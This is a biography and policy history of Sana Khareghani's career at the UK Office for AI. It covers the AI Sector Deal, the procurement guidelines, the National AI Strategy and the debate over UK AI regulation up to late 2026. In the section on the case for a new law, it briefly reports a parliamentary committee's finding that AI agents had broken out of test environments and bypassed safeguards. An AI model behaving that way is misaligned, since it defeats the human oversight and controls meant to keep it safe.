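# Sana Khareghani's career in UK artificial intelligence policy

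## Education, early career and appointment to the Office for AI

Sana Khareghani is a computer scientist and former management consultant who was the first head of the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence (the Office for AI), from 2018 to 2022. Two government departments shared the Office, and its first job was to carry out the AI Sector Deal, a 2018 agreement between the government and industry on funding, skills and the adoption of AI. Under Khareghani, the Office also produced the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan published in September 2021. Her career matters to UK AI policy mainly because she ran the Office while that policy grew from a funding agreement into a national plan. London Tech Week's 2026 biography, *Sana Khareghani*, lists her later posts as Chief Strategy Officer of Era4, a company that supplies computing capacity for AI; AI policy lead for Responsible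 AI UK, a £35 million research programme; and professor of practice in AI at King's College London.

### Education and first jobs

Khareghani has an MBA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a BSc in computer science, but her biographies leave it unclear whether the BSc is also from MIT. CogX's *Sana Khareghani*, a conference biography from her time in office, lists "a BSc in Computer Science and an MBA from" MIT, and the Emirati foundation MBRF uses nearly the same words. IFOW (2024), the Institute for the Future of Work, called her "a graduate of MIT" when she joined its board of trustees, which would be true even if only the MBA were from there. Champions Speakers' *Sana Khareghani*, a speaking agency's page, comes closest to separating the two degrees, saying she earned a computer science degree "and later an MBA" from MIT. This wording slightly suggests two universities,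 but the agency may not have intended the distinction.

She began as a software engineer at large companies and start-ups, then became a management consultant. According to CogX, she advised senior officials in North America, Europe and the Middle East. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Sana Khareghani* describes her as an adviser to the "C-suite", or top company executives, so she may have had both government and business clients.

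Neither biography names an employer, but two speaker directories, Champions Speakers and International Women's Day's *Book IWD Speaker*, give names and years. According to both, she started as a software engineer at MDA in 2001, moved to systems engineering and quality assurance at Hemedex, was managing projects at Ruckus Network by 2004 (one directory writes "Ruckus Networks") and joined the consultancy Booz & Company in 2007. Only Champions Speakers dates the move to Hemedex, to 2003. The gap between 2004 and 2007 would leave room for a two-year MBA, though neither directory dates the degree.

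This chronology is plausible but weakly supported. International Women's Day warns that its information comes from the speaker or the speaker's agency, and the two lists match so closely that they probably come from the same CV. They may also start too late. In February 2024 IFOW credited her with more than 25 years in technology and business, which would put her first job in early 1999 at the latest, about two years before MDA. Either the directories leave out an earlier job or someone rounded the figure up.

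### From consultancy to the civil service

Khareghani already worked for the government when it chose her to run the Office for AI. Research Professional News, which reported the appointment in May 2018, called her "a civil servant and computer scientist". Her earlier post was probably in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the work of other departments. According to both speaker directories, she joined it in 2013 as Senior Advisor for Strategic Change. They don't specify what she worked on there or whether she stayed until 2018, and this account relies on them for the post itself.

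In Global Government Forum's interview *Innovation 2023 five minutes with… Sana Khareghani* (2023), Khareghani confirmed that she came to the civil service from industry and had since gone back. She seems to have found it a strange place to work at first. She advised newcomers to find long-serving officials who are exceptional at the job, watch what they do and try to understand why, because people who never learn how things get done "run to stand still". She disliked the many layers, and the procedures that stay complicated even when everyone agrees on the solution. She liked the scale of the problems and being able to see the effects of her work in people's daily lives.

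### The AI Sector Deal and her task

The job Khareghani took in 2018 grew out of the Industrial Strategy, the economic plan that Theresa May's government published in November 2017. The plan included a series of "sector deals", in which the government and an industry each promised money and action to raise the industry's productivity. The first four covered AI, life sciences, construction and the automotive sector. The plan also named AI and data as one of four "Grand Challenges", areas in which the government wanted the UK to lead the world.

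Much of the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* came from *Growing the AI Industry in the UK*, an independent review led in 2017 by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, later Facebook's vice president of AI. They proposed ways to improve the institutions that support AI, train more people and open up access to data. The government took up their recommendations and grouped the deal's commitments under the five headings of the Industrial Strategy: ideas, people, infrastructure, business environment and places. The commitments included money for research and more experimental measures, such as a promise to explore "data trusts", arrangements that let organisations share data under agreed rights and responsibilities.

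The Deal also provided for an AI Council, which would bring together leading figures from universities and industry, with the Office for AI supporting it as a "delivery body" inside government. A separate Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would advise on the ethical use of data and AI, so that role was outside Khareghani's unit from the start. Trendall's *Government names DeepMind chief as top AI adviser* traces the Office's creation to the Industrial Strategy of November 2017, but the Deal, published five months later, still referred to it in the future tense.

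The Office belonged jointly to Greg Clark's Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and Matt Hancock's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. This arrangement followed from the Deal, which both ministers had signed. According to Research Professional News, Khareghani's task was to establish an implementation plan for each section of the Deal and decide how to measure progress on each. This meant coordinating the ministries, research funders, universities and companies that had made the promises. The Office also took on the AI and Data Grand Challenge, according to the UK government's 2019 progress report, *AI Sector Deal*.

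### Who ran the Office

In 2018 UKAuthority, a news site on technology in the public sector, misleadingly reported that the government had recruited Demis Hassabis, Tabitha Goldstaub and Wendy Hall "to head government's new Office for AI". None of the three was head of the Office, and the same article gave their actual roles further down.

The UK government announced the appointments in *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*. Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company DeepMind, became an adviser to the Office, to give guidance from industry on building the country's skills and capability. Goldstaub, co-founder of CognitionX, which connects businesses with AI experts, became chair and spokesperson of the AI Council and AI Business Champion. Hall became Skills Champion. The champions were to work with ministers on the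 AI and Data Grand Challenge, bringing in views from industry and raising the subject's profile.

Khareghani ran the Office. CogX gives her full title as "Deputy Director, Head of Office for AI". Deputy director is the entry grade of the UK's senior civil service, so more senior officials, and then ministers, ranked above her.

Sources differ on the AI Council's relationship to Khareghani's Office. Trendall reported that the Council would oversee the Office's work, but according to the Deal and the report of her appointment, the Office supports the Council. The Council's official duties were to advise the government on its own use of AI, promote cooperation between industries, help businesses understand the technology and identify barriers to growth. None of these gave it authority over civil servants. In May 2019 the UK government was still promising that the Council would hold its first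 meeting by the summer, so for roughly her first year Khareghani had a Council chair to work with, but the Council itself had not met.

### The £1 billion

In its biography of Khareghani, Responsible AI UK writes that she led the team to "invest £1billion in the UK AI ecosystem". MBRF's biography gives the figure as "nearly £1 billion". The figure is the headline value of the AI Sector Deal, which the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) calls the "near £1 billion" deal.

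The exact figure was up to £0.95 billion, which the UK government divided in the Deal into up to £603 million of newly allocated funding from government, industry and universities, and up to £342 million from existing budgets. The total excluded a further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles. It also excluded the £1.7 billion that the government had by then announced for the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, a research competition open to many sectors, although AI companies could bid for some of that money.

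On 26 April 2018, the UK government (2018) put new private investment at almost £300 million and newly allocated government funding for AI research at more than £300 million, which together roughly account for the £603 million. If the existing budgets were all public, about £650 million of the package, or a little over two-thirds, came from the government and universities. More than half of that was already budgeted, and new public money made up only about a third of the headline figure.

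Several of the items also predated the Deal. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research, had already allocated £300 million to data science and AI, and the Deal listed this next to £83 million for 159 EPSRC grants and £42 million for the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. UKAuthority's *New document highlights £1 billion funding to promote development of artificial intelligence* reported at the time that the document repeated several measures the government had already announced. Other items combined public money with commitments from companies. For example, the Challenge Fund would put £93 million into robots and AI for dangerous places such as nuclear sites and deep mines, and industry committed £69 million to the same programme.

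The private money was less firm than the total suggests. Capacity's *UK government unveils £1bn AI drive* (2018) reported that Chrysalix, a Canadian venture capital firm, planned to invest £110 million, and Bdaily's *Industrial Strategy* (2018) reported £35 million from the Japanese firm Global Brain. These two sums make up about half of the private contribution, and both were plans to back young companies over the coming years. The Deal itself is vaguer about Chrysalix, which expected to put 40 to 60% of a $250 million fund through its new European base. If those were US dollars, £110 million was close to the top of that range, and was correct only if everything passing through the European base counted as investment in the UK.

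Clark and Hancock announced the whole package on 26 April 2018, before Khareghani took charge; news of her appointment came in May. The verb "invest" therefore overstates her team's role, because ministers had agreed the sum and the money belonged to research funders, universities and companies. International Women's Day goes further, claiming that she "led work that shaped" the investment. That could be right only if she had helped to prepare the Deal from an earlier post, and none of her biographies mentions such work. Champions Speakers is promotional in tone, but its verb, "oversaw", is the most accurate.

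The money still needed oversight, since "up to £0.95 billion" was a maximum and promised funding might not be delivered. By May 2019 the UK government could cite 16 new centres for doctoral training, which would produce 1,000 PhDs over five years, and £50 million for five centres applying AI to medical images and tissue samples. It had also allocated up to £79 million to three programmes in engineering, urban planning and healthcare. Three data trust pilots had finished, covering the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich. The progress report followed the Deal's five headings, as an implementation plan for each section would suggest, but it gave no running total against the £0.95 billion, so readers could not tell how much of the promised money had been paid out.

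## Leading the Office for AI and the National AI Strategy, 2018 to 2021

### Guidance for public bodies

Alongside its work on the AI Sector Deal, Khareghani's Office wrote advice for public bodies considering using AI. With the Government Digital Service, which sets standards for government technology, it published a guide to deciding whether AI suits a problem. In 2019 the two organisations worked with the Alan Turing Institute on guidance about ethics and safety, covering the harms AI systems can cause and measures to counteract them.

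The Office also spent about a year and a half working on guidance for buying AI with the World Economic Forum, a Geneva organisation that promotes cooperation between governments and companies. The Forum started the project in November 2018. In September 2019 it published a first version for governments in general, and the Office published a draft adapted to UK law. Computer Weekly's *Government launches guidelines for AI procurement* reported that a pilot would begin that autumn. On 8 June 2020 the Office published the final version, the UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), and the Forum released a toolkit for use in any country, *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020).

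Most of the work the guidelines require comes before a department invites bids. The department should assemble a team that includes data specialists, commercial staff and people who know the service, then find out what data it holds and how good that data is. If no data will be available, there is no point in discussing AI. The team should also start an impact assessment covering public benefit, possible bias, unintended consequences and the system's lifetime cost, and revisit it at each "go/no go" decision.

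The invitation to tender should describe the problem and leave the solution to suppliers. The buyer should explain why AI might help, disclose known flaws in its data, and ask how each supplier's model works and what data it was trained on. It should avoid "black box" systems, whose reasoning its staff cannot follow, partly because another supplier would struggle to take them over later. When comparing bids, it should look for evidence that suppliers test their models under a range of conditions and guard against unfair discrimination. After signing the contract, it should keep testing the system, train staff to use it, and plan for what happens to the system and its data at the end.

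### An example: inspecting MOT garages

The World Economic Forum included a British purchase in the toolkit's workbook. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) supervises the MOT, the roadworthiness test for most UK vehicles more than three years old. Each year 66,000 testers carry out 40 million tests in 23,000 garages. The agency held a lot of data about this testing but couldn't use it well enough to decide which garages to inspect.

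The agency began with an open day, where it explained its problems to suppliers and collected ideas. Its invitation to tender described the outcomes it wanted and did not ask for AI. The agency realised what AI could do for it only when the bids arrived, and learned more once work had started. It paid suppliers for time and materials at agreed rates and kept all the intellectual property. Suppliers could see some of the data, but only on site.

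One supplier built the model and another tested it. The model grouped garages by their behaviour over three months, using the length of each test, the time of day and whether the result was expected. The agency used the model to give each garage a risk score, and checked it against garages and testers already known to have broken the rules. A person still examines the score and decides whether to act on it.

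According to the Forum, examiners' preparation time for enforcement visits fell by 50% and disciplinary action against garages increased. The Forum concludes that standards are now better enforced, but this is less well supported than the time saved, because the Forum gives no figures for the disciplinary action and no comparison with garages chosen the old way.

The case also exposes a difficulty in the guidelines. The DVSA followed their recommendation to describe a problem without specifying the technology, but it could hardly have started an AI impact assessment at the outset, because it didn't yet know that it was buying AI. The UK Government's brief advice for such cases is to discuss the effects with the department's technical architect or chief digital officer and add suitable terms to the contract. The agency also had not fully planned for maintaining the system once it was running,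 and had to work out with its suppliers how to strengthen its own team's skills.

### Pilots, criticism and later use

The DVSA example was an illustration, and other bodies piloted the guidelines. The World Economic Forum (2020) reported that the business department and the Food Standards Agency used them in actual purchases. The Department for Transport and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory took part in workshops, which helped the government refine the text and write step-by-step instructions. In the United Arab Emirates, Dubai's electricity and water authority tried the guidelines on a proposal for a chatbot that would answer executives' questions about its data. The announcement does not describe what the two British buyers purchased or how the purchases turned out, so although it is good evidence that officials used the guidelines, it is weak evidence that they bought better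 systems as a result.

The sharpest criticism came soon after the first version appeared, from Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law. His *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement* reviewed the Forum's text, which he considered substantially the same as the UK draft. He thought the advice on data was strong but assumed skills that most public authorities lacked. He called the guidelines in most other respects an "issue-spotting instrument". For example, buyers had to reconcile a supplier's trade secrets with a public body's duties under administrative law, while legal scholars were still debating how to do so. He suggested that governments hire data specialists first and begin with uses that have little effect on people's rights. He also doubted that governments would learn much from the pilots, and advised other countries to "wait and see".

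The 2020 toolkit dealt with part of this. It contained eight yes-or-no questions about risk and linked the answers to requirements that a buyer should put in its tender. For instance, a department without the skills to judge a system's performance should expect more information from the supplier about how it manages the system. The World Economic Forum also discussed common uses by level of risk, from email spam filters at the low end to policing and social services at the high end, where it wanted very clear rules. The toolkit left the legal questions open. It still advised buyers to ask for a way to appeal against an AI system's decisions and to share intellectual property on terms that are "mutually beneficial and fair", but gave little explanation of how to do either.

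Caroline Dinenage, then digital minister, took the opposite view to Sanchez-Graells and urged public bodies around the world to adopt the guidelines. Some did, and the World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) reported pilots at the São Paulo metro and a Brazilian hospital, Hospital das Clínicas. A later UK Government procurement notice, *Improving transparency of AI use in procurement*, still referred buyers to the guidelines.

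Khareghani helped steer the project, and the World Economic Forum thanked her and her deputy, Stephen Hennigan, as members of the steering and working group. Sabine Gerdon, whom the Office had seconded to the Forum, was one of the workbook's lead authors. Another was a director of government affairs at Splunk, a software company that works with public bodies and was therefore a potential supplier to the buyers the workbook advised.

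### The AI Council's Roadmap

The AI Council published its *AI Roadmap* in January 2021. It made 16 recommendations to the government, the main one being to write a national AI strategy. The Council wanted the strategy to build on the Sector Deal but adapt as the technology changed. The Council and the Alan Turing Institute also surveyed people working in AI. Of those who replied, 81% agreed that there were significant barriers to recruiting and keeping top AI talent in their field, and only 18% thought that enough training was available to the existing workforce.

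The Office provided the Council's secretariat, received its advice, and later published the strategy it was asking for. The recommendations were the Council members' own. Khareghani's role was to explain them and, presumably, to prepare the government's response.

In March 2021 she discussed the Roadmap with the Whitehall and Industry Group (WIG), a membership body that connects government and business. According to WIG's *Virtual Live Briefing with Sana Khareghani* (2021), she covered how companies of all sizes were adopting AI and how the Roadmap was shaping the next stage of UK policy. WIG gave the aim as making the UK one of the best places in the world "to live with, work with and develop AI". Ministers used almost the same phrase in the National AI Strategy six months later.

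Khareghani also appeared with the Council's chair, Tabitha Goldstaub, on *All things AI* (2021), a podcast published on 31 March by The Data Lab, a data innovation centre at the University of Edinburgh. The Data Lab's chief executive, Gillian Docherty, interviewed them. The head of the Office and the chair of its outside advisers were thus presenting UK AI policy together while the Strategy was still being prepared.

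### The National AI Strategy

The Office published the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) on 22 September 2021. Nadine Dorries, the digital secretary, presented it to Parliament, and she and the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, signed the foreword. The policy was therefore the ministers' own, and a conference biography from CompTIA (2023), a technology trade association, accurately credits Khareghani, a senior official, with "leading the team to publish" the Strategy.

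The strategy's first part, on long-term investment, covered the supply of people, data, computing power and finance. The government could use labour market research that the Office had published earlier that year. Employers had advertised more than 110,000 jobs in AI and data science in 2020, and half of the firms surveyed said a lack of suitable candidates had affected their business plans. More than half had no women among their AI staff. The government was already paying for master's courses that let graduates of other subjects move into AI. Over 1,200 students enrolled in the first year. More than 40% of all students on the courses were women, and 70% were studying outside London and the South East.

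The second part aimed to spread the benefits of AI to every sector and region. The Office and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, would run a joint programme for industries that had much to gain from AI but used little of it. This part also included plans for health, defence and government purchasing. The third part, on governance, included a promised white paper on regulation, work on technical standards, and support for "AI assurance", meaning audits, certificates and other checks that let outsiders judge whether a system is trustworthy.

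The government said it had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014. This total covered past spending, some of it under the Sector Deal, and was not the Strategy's budget.

The main actions had the following deadlines, counted from publication:

| Deadline | Investment | Sectors and regions | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (December 2021) | Framework for making data more available; digital and AI training through Skills Bootcamps | Defence AI Strategy; consultation on copyright and patents; talks on a draft strategy for AI in health and social care | Roadmap for AI assurance; details of how the Ministry of Defence will adopt and use AI |
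| 6 months (March 2022) | Review of the UK's computing needs; new visa routes | Research on spreading AI through the economy; public collection of real-world AI challenges | White paper on regulation; pilot of an AI Standards Hub; analysis for a standard on algorithmic transparency; monitoring of AI safety |
| 12 months and beyond | National AI Research and Innovation Programme; review of semiconductor supply chains | Joint programme of the Office and UKRI | Updated guidance on ethics and safety; work on catastrophic risks |

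Khareghani's Office was responsible for overall delivery, but much of the work was outside its control. Of the ten actions due within three months, six depended on other named bodies, including the Ministry of Defence, the Department for Education and the Intellectual Property Office. As a unit under a deputy director, the Office could coordinate these bodies and report delays, but it had no obvious way to make them act.

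Some of the commitments were also too vague to test. A department could "consider" publishing more data, or "begin engagement" on a health strategy, without changing anything. The UK Government promised to address this with a detailed plan for carrying out the first stage, due later in 2021, and quantitative indicators published at regular intervals. The AI Council, which had outside expertise and had called for the Strategy, would help hold ministers to account, but it relied on the Office for its secretariat.

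The most important governance promise was a white paper on regulation. The government had scheduled it for early 2022 but published it in March 2023, after Khareghani had left the Office.

### Long-term and catastrophic risk

In the Strategy, ministers also wrote that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI), which is the risk that AI with abilities as broad as a person's would pursue goals that conflict with human interests. They acknowledged that AGI might sound like science fiction and that researchers had been promising great advances "about 20 years away" since the 1950s, but wrote that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

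The government's first priority was still the economic and social effects of existing AI systems. It expected AI to transform society well before anyone built AGI, and listed present dangers such as deepfakes, attacks on critical infrastructure and targeted disinformation from authoritarian states.

Three commitments followed. Within six months, the government would set up teams to scan for developments in AI safety over the medium and long term. The Office would coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across departments, including whether the government had enough in-house technical experts and whether research infrastructure would help. Over a year or more, officials would work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

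This was a clear statement for a government to make in 2021, but the plan behind it was thin. Ministers attached no budget to the three commitments, created no dedicated safety body, and did not say which risks would count as catastrophic. They gave the central task to Khareghani's Office, which was also promoting AI adoption and overseeing the rest of the Strategy.

### International work

The Strategy also included international commitments. The UK had helped to found the Global Partnership on AI, in which governments and outside experts cooperate on AI policy. By September 2021 the business department had announced £1 million for the partnership's research on data trusts, which the UK had already piloted. The government also promised further investment in the partnership.

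Khareghani co-chaired the expert group on computing power for AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The OECD created the group in late 2020 and first called it a task force. Policymakers had paid close attention to data and algorithms but much less to the machines that AI runs on. The group was to help the OECD work out how to measure and compare the computing capacity available in different countries.

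Khareghani's term as a co-chair of the OECD's AI compute task force cannot have begun before late 2020, and the work probably started the following year, since Strier (2021), in *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, still called the task force "forthcoming". Keith Strier, another co-chair, was a vice president at NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and stood to gain if governments decided they needed more computing power. When the OECD listed Khareghani as a former co-chair, it also described her as the former head of the Office. By then Jennifer Tyldesley, another official from the UK's digital department, was a co-chair. This suggests that the position was tied to a government job and that Khareghani gave it up in 2022 at the latest.

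On 28 February 2023, the OECD published *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, a guide to assessing a country's computing needs and planning to meet them. It had consulted one of its AI expert groups, very probably this one. The UK had promised to review its own needs by March 2022, but almost a year later the OECD found that no country had data on its national AI computing capacity or a targeted plan for it.

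## The outline of UK AI regulation and her departure in 2022

The white paper on AI regulation, the formal policy proposal that ministers had promised in the National AI Strategy, began in Khareghani's Office. In *How the UK set out to regulate AI* (2024), an article for the Foundation for Science and Technology, Khareghani recalled that her team "came up with the outline framework" while she led it. The government published the framework as a policy paper in July 2022 and as a white paper in March 2023, after she had left. It relied on existing regulators and shared principles rather than a new AI law, and the UK still had no dedicated AI law in December 2026.

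### Her case for relying on existing regulators

Khareghani argues that companies won't adopt AI without clear rules, because none of them wants to be the one that made a change "without the regulator on their side". She gives the example of finance, where the government had to encourage innovation by creating sandboxes, schemes in which firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

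The next question was who should make the rules. The UK already had regulators with expertise in their own areas. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had led the thinking on data, which Khareghani calls "the fuel for AI". Others, such as the medicines and medical devices regulator, were looking at how AI was used in their sectors. Her team's conversations with them and with outside advisers led to context-specific regulation, in which the rules depend on where and how someone uses AI.

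She adds four requirements. Regulation should be based on risk, an approach she compares to the EU's AI Act. It should be coherent, meaning simple, clear and predictable. It should be proportionate and adaptable, so the government would work out the approach with regulators and avoid "coming in hard with rules and regulations". Regulators should also coordinate, so that they can help each other and everyone knows where each one's responsibility begins and ends.

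The claim about adoption is more convincing for finance, where firms already answer to a powerful regulator, than for the whole economy. In 2021 the UK ranked first in Europe and third in the world for private investment in AI companies, at $4.65 billion, without any law written for AI. Investment in AI companies is not adoption by other businesses, but unclear rules had evidently not deterred all investors. Her premise that uncertainty holds companies back could also support the opposite policy, since a binding law might reassure them more than voluntary guidance would.

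### The July 2022 policy paper

Ministers told Parliament about the policy paper on 18 July 2022 (Hansard, *AI: Pro-Innovation Approach to Regulation*, 2022). The UK government's paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), has forewords by Nadine Dorries and Kwasi Kwarteng, the ministers who had also signed the Strategy. Khareghani's slides, *AI Regulation in the UK*, repeat much of the paper almost word for word, so they are a good guide to the official framework but reveal little about any views of her own that differed from it.

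The paper and the slides list the same four problems:

- Lack of clarity. Companies often have to interpret how laws written for other purposes apply to AI, which is hardest for small firms without legal support.
- Overlaps. Several regulators may oversee the same use of AI for the same reason and make contradictory demands.
- Inconsistency. Regulators have different powers, and some have done more about AI than others, so controls vary from sector to sector.
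- Gaps. Existing law may deal poorly with some current risks and with others still to come.

The UK government mentioned gaps such as the need to explain decisions made by AI, give developers reasons to put safety first, and settle who is responsible for what.

The response was a set of six principles for all sectors. AI should be safe, technically secure, suitably transparent and fair. A legal person (an individual or organisation) should always be accountable for AI's results, and people should be able to contest those results. Each regulator would decide what the principles meant in its own field and whether companies had to show they followed them. For instance, a regulator might prohibit unexplainable AI decisions in tribunals, where people have a right to challenge the logic of an accusation.

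The government also declined to give a single definition of AI. It named two characteristics that make it difficult to regulate. AI systems are adaptive, because they learn from data and their logic can be hard to explain, and autonomous, because they can act without continuing human control. Regulators could then write more detailed definitions for their own sectors. Ministers rejected a central list of risks, arguing that it would soon be out of date and could not distinguish between similar systems in different settings.

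The UK government acknowledged that a context-specific approach would be less uniform than a central one, and that some regulators lacked the powers or expertise to carry it out. The principles would have no legal force at first, and regulators were to try guidance and voluntary measures before anything stricter. The government saw no need for legislation "at this stage" but did not rule it out.

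### The regulators' cooperation forum

Three regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum themselves about two years before the policy paper: the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority, and Ofcom, the communications regulator. They announced it on 1 July 2020 in Ofcom's *UK regulators join forces to ensure online services work well* (2020). The Financial Conduct Authority became a full member in April 2021, according to the UK government's *The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*. Khareghani's article misleadingly presents the forum, which she calls the "Coordination Forum", as created along with the principles to meet the framework's aims.

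The forum's original subject was also different. The CMA, ICO and Ofcom said in their launch document, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, that its purpose was to coordinate the regulation of online services. It later moved towards AI, and by July 2022 it had published research on the harms and benefits of algorithms and on ways to audit them. Khareghani was right that it could help with her framework, and she credited it in her slides with bringing overlaps increasingly under control. But the regulators did not create it for that purpose, and it predates even the Strategy's promise of a white paper.

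### An example: screening job applications

Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, and its developer trained it on records of past hiring. The tool gives women low scores because the employers in those records seldom hired them. The UK government named job applications as a case where AI can greatly affect people's lives, so the outcomes and the data used to reach them should be justifiable and not arbitrary.

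At least two regulators could act. The ICO could examine how the software company used personal data to train the tool and how the employer used the applicants' data, since data protection law covers both uses and has specific requirements for automated decisions. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could look into discrimination under the Equality Act. By 2022 the Commission had made AI a strategic priority and promised guidance on how the Act applies to automated decisions.

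Context-specific regulation is meant to work this way, with each regulator applying a law it knows well. But the two regulators could define fairness differently, and the employer would need to satisfy both. The cooperation forum might not help, because the Equality and Human Rights Commission was not one of its four members.

Some of the gap would remain even if the two agreed. A rejected applicant might not know that the employer had used AI, and so might never complain. The principles called for transparency and testing but didn't make either compulsory, so the applicant could rely only on existing legal rights. The accountability principle required someone to be responsible for the fault, but didn't specify whether that was the employer, which made the decision, or the software company, which chose the training data and was better placed to find the bias.

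### Her departure and the end of the Office

Khareghani left the Office in 2022, but the month is unconfirmed. In her article she writes that she was "no longer in the government" when the white paper appeared, but gives no date or reason for leaving. The July 2022 policy paper is consistent with her account that the outline dates from her time as head, but it doesn't show whether she was still in post when ministers published it.

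Her successor is also unconfirmed, as neither her article nor the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page names one. According to that page, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which presented the white paper in March 2023, has absorbed the Office into its AI Policy Directorate. The unit that Khareghani had built up thus lost its separate identity.

The page is undated and probably predates another reorganisation. By November 2026 there was a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined its work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

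### What changed in the white paper

The government presented its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, to Parliament on 29 March 2023. Khareghani's slides date it to July 2023, possibly through confusion with the policy paper of July 2022. The white paper missed both the Strategy's deadline and the policy paper's later target of the end of 2022.

Ministers kept most of the outline. The six principles became five, mainly because they combined safety and security:

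| July 2022 policy paper and Khareghani's slides | March 2023 white paper |
|---|---|
| AI is used safely | Safety, security and robustness |
| AI is technically secure and functions as designed | Safety, security and robustness |
| AI is appropriately transparent and explainable | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
| Fairness | Fairness |
| A legal person is responsible for AI | Accountability and governance |
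| Routes to redress or contestability | Contestability and redress |

The larger change was in coordination. In 2022 the government had proposed only a small coordinating layer, and many respondents wanted more central support. The government now planned to monitor the whole framework, assess AI risks across the economy and look for gaps between regulators. It would do this itself rather than create an AI regulator.

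Ministers still did not intend to legislate at first, because they thought rigid requirements could hold back innovation and would be hard to adapt. They expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators later, "when parliamentary time allows", to have due regard to the principles, but would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

Even that duty would have applied only to regulators. In the hiring example, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission would have had to consider the fairness principle, but the employer and the software company would have had no new legal obligations.

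### The case for a new law

Two parliamentary committees made a strong case against this approach in 2026. The first, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, is made up of MPs and peers and took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, it called the law "patchy and confused". It found that no single body coordinated AI regulation and that people harmed in the gaps could not get redress. These findings are close to the government's own list of problems from 2022, which suggests that four years of relying on existing regulators had not solved them.

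The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objected that the law gives developers too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. The employer with the hiring tool would be in this position. The committee wanted an AI Bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. It agreed with Khareghani that rules should depend on risk, but wanted them to be binding and to apply to developers.

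The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised a more basic difficulty on 18 November. Some of the dangers it described from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, arise before anyone uses a model in a particular sector. It reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee identified ten gaps, including no legal power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no powers to halt deployment.

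Context-specific regulation does not handle this problem well. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, defended the approach in her foreword to the white paper by pointing out that a chatbot is riskier when it gives medical advice than when it summarises an article. Her argument holds for risks that depend on use, but if a model escapes from its developer's test environment, there may be no sector involved and no obvious regulator to deal with it.

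Khareghani's article predates both reports but partly answers them. She describes AI regulation as a "big monolithic thing" that has to start somewhere. The UK began with applications, while the EU took a different approach and the US was looking at the whole subject. She thinks the starting point doesn't matter and suspects the answer "will be somewhere in the middle".

This allows that the UK might need to go beyond rules for particular uses, but it is a weak defence of the UK's choice. Khareghani does not say which parts of the other approaches the UK should adopt, or whether adopting them would require a law. The starting point also matters to anyone harmed before the different systems converge.

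### UK AI legislation in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the government left open the possibility of further AI regulation. On 16 September, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson saying that the existing framework might not "always be sufficient" as AI improved. In October, Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reported that ministers had proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give them broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. On 20 November, though, the government's reply to the human rights committee emphasised the role of existing regulators.

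Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that agreement on international principles should come before further national legislation. Under the plan the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. During its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, the UK would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and beneficial uses. Burnham acknowledged that the cyber security bill did not fully deal with AI's wider challenges, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), but the government had no timetable for an AI Bill.

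On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended the UK's lack of an AI law. He said that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law, Corbett reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026). EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reported that he also rejected compulsory outside testing before release. He argued that the UK depends on advanced American systems and that more rules could make them harder to obtain.

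Reynolds defended much the same reliance on sector regulators that Khareghani's team had outlined, but for a different reason. Khareghani had argued that British companies need clear rules before they will use AI, whereas he feared that more rules would prevent them from getting the best AI.

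## King's College London, Responsible AI UK and industry since 2022

Khareghani had been out of government for about four years when Reynolds was defending the UK's approach. She first went into consultancy. According to two speaker directories, International Women's Day and Champions Speakers, her own advisory firm, SKB Advisory, dates from 2022. She took up her university and research posts a year later.

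### Dating her posts

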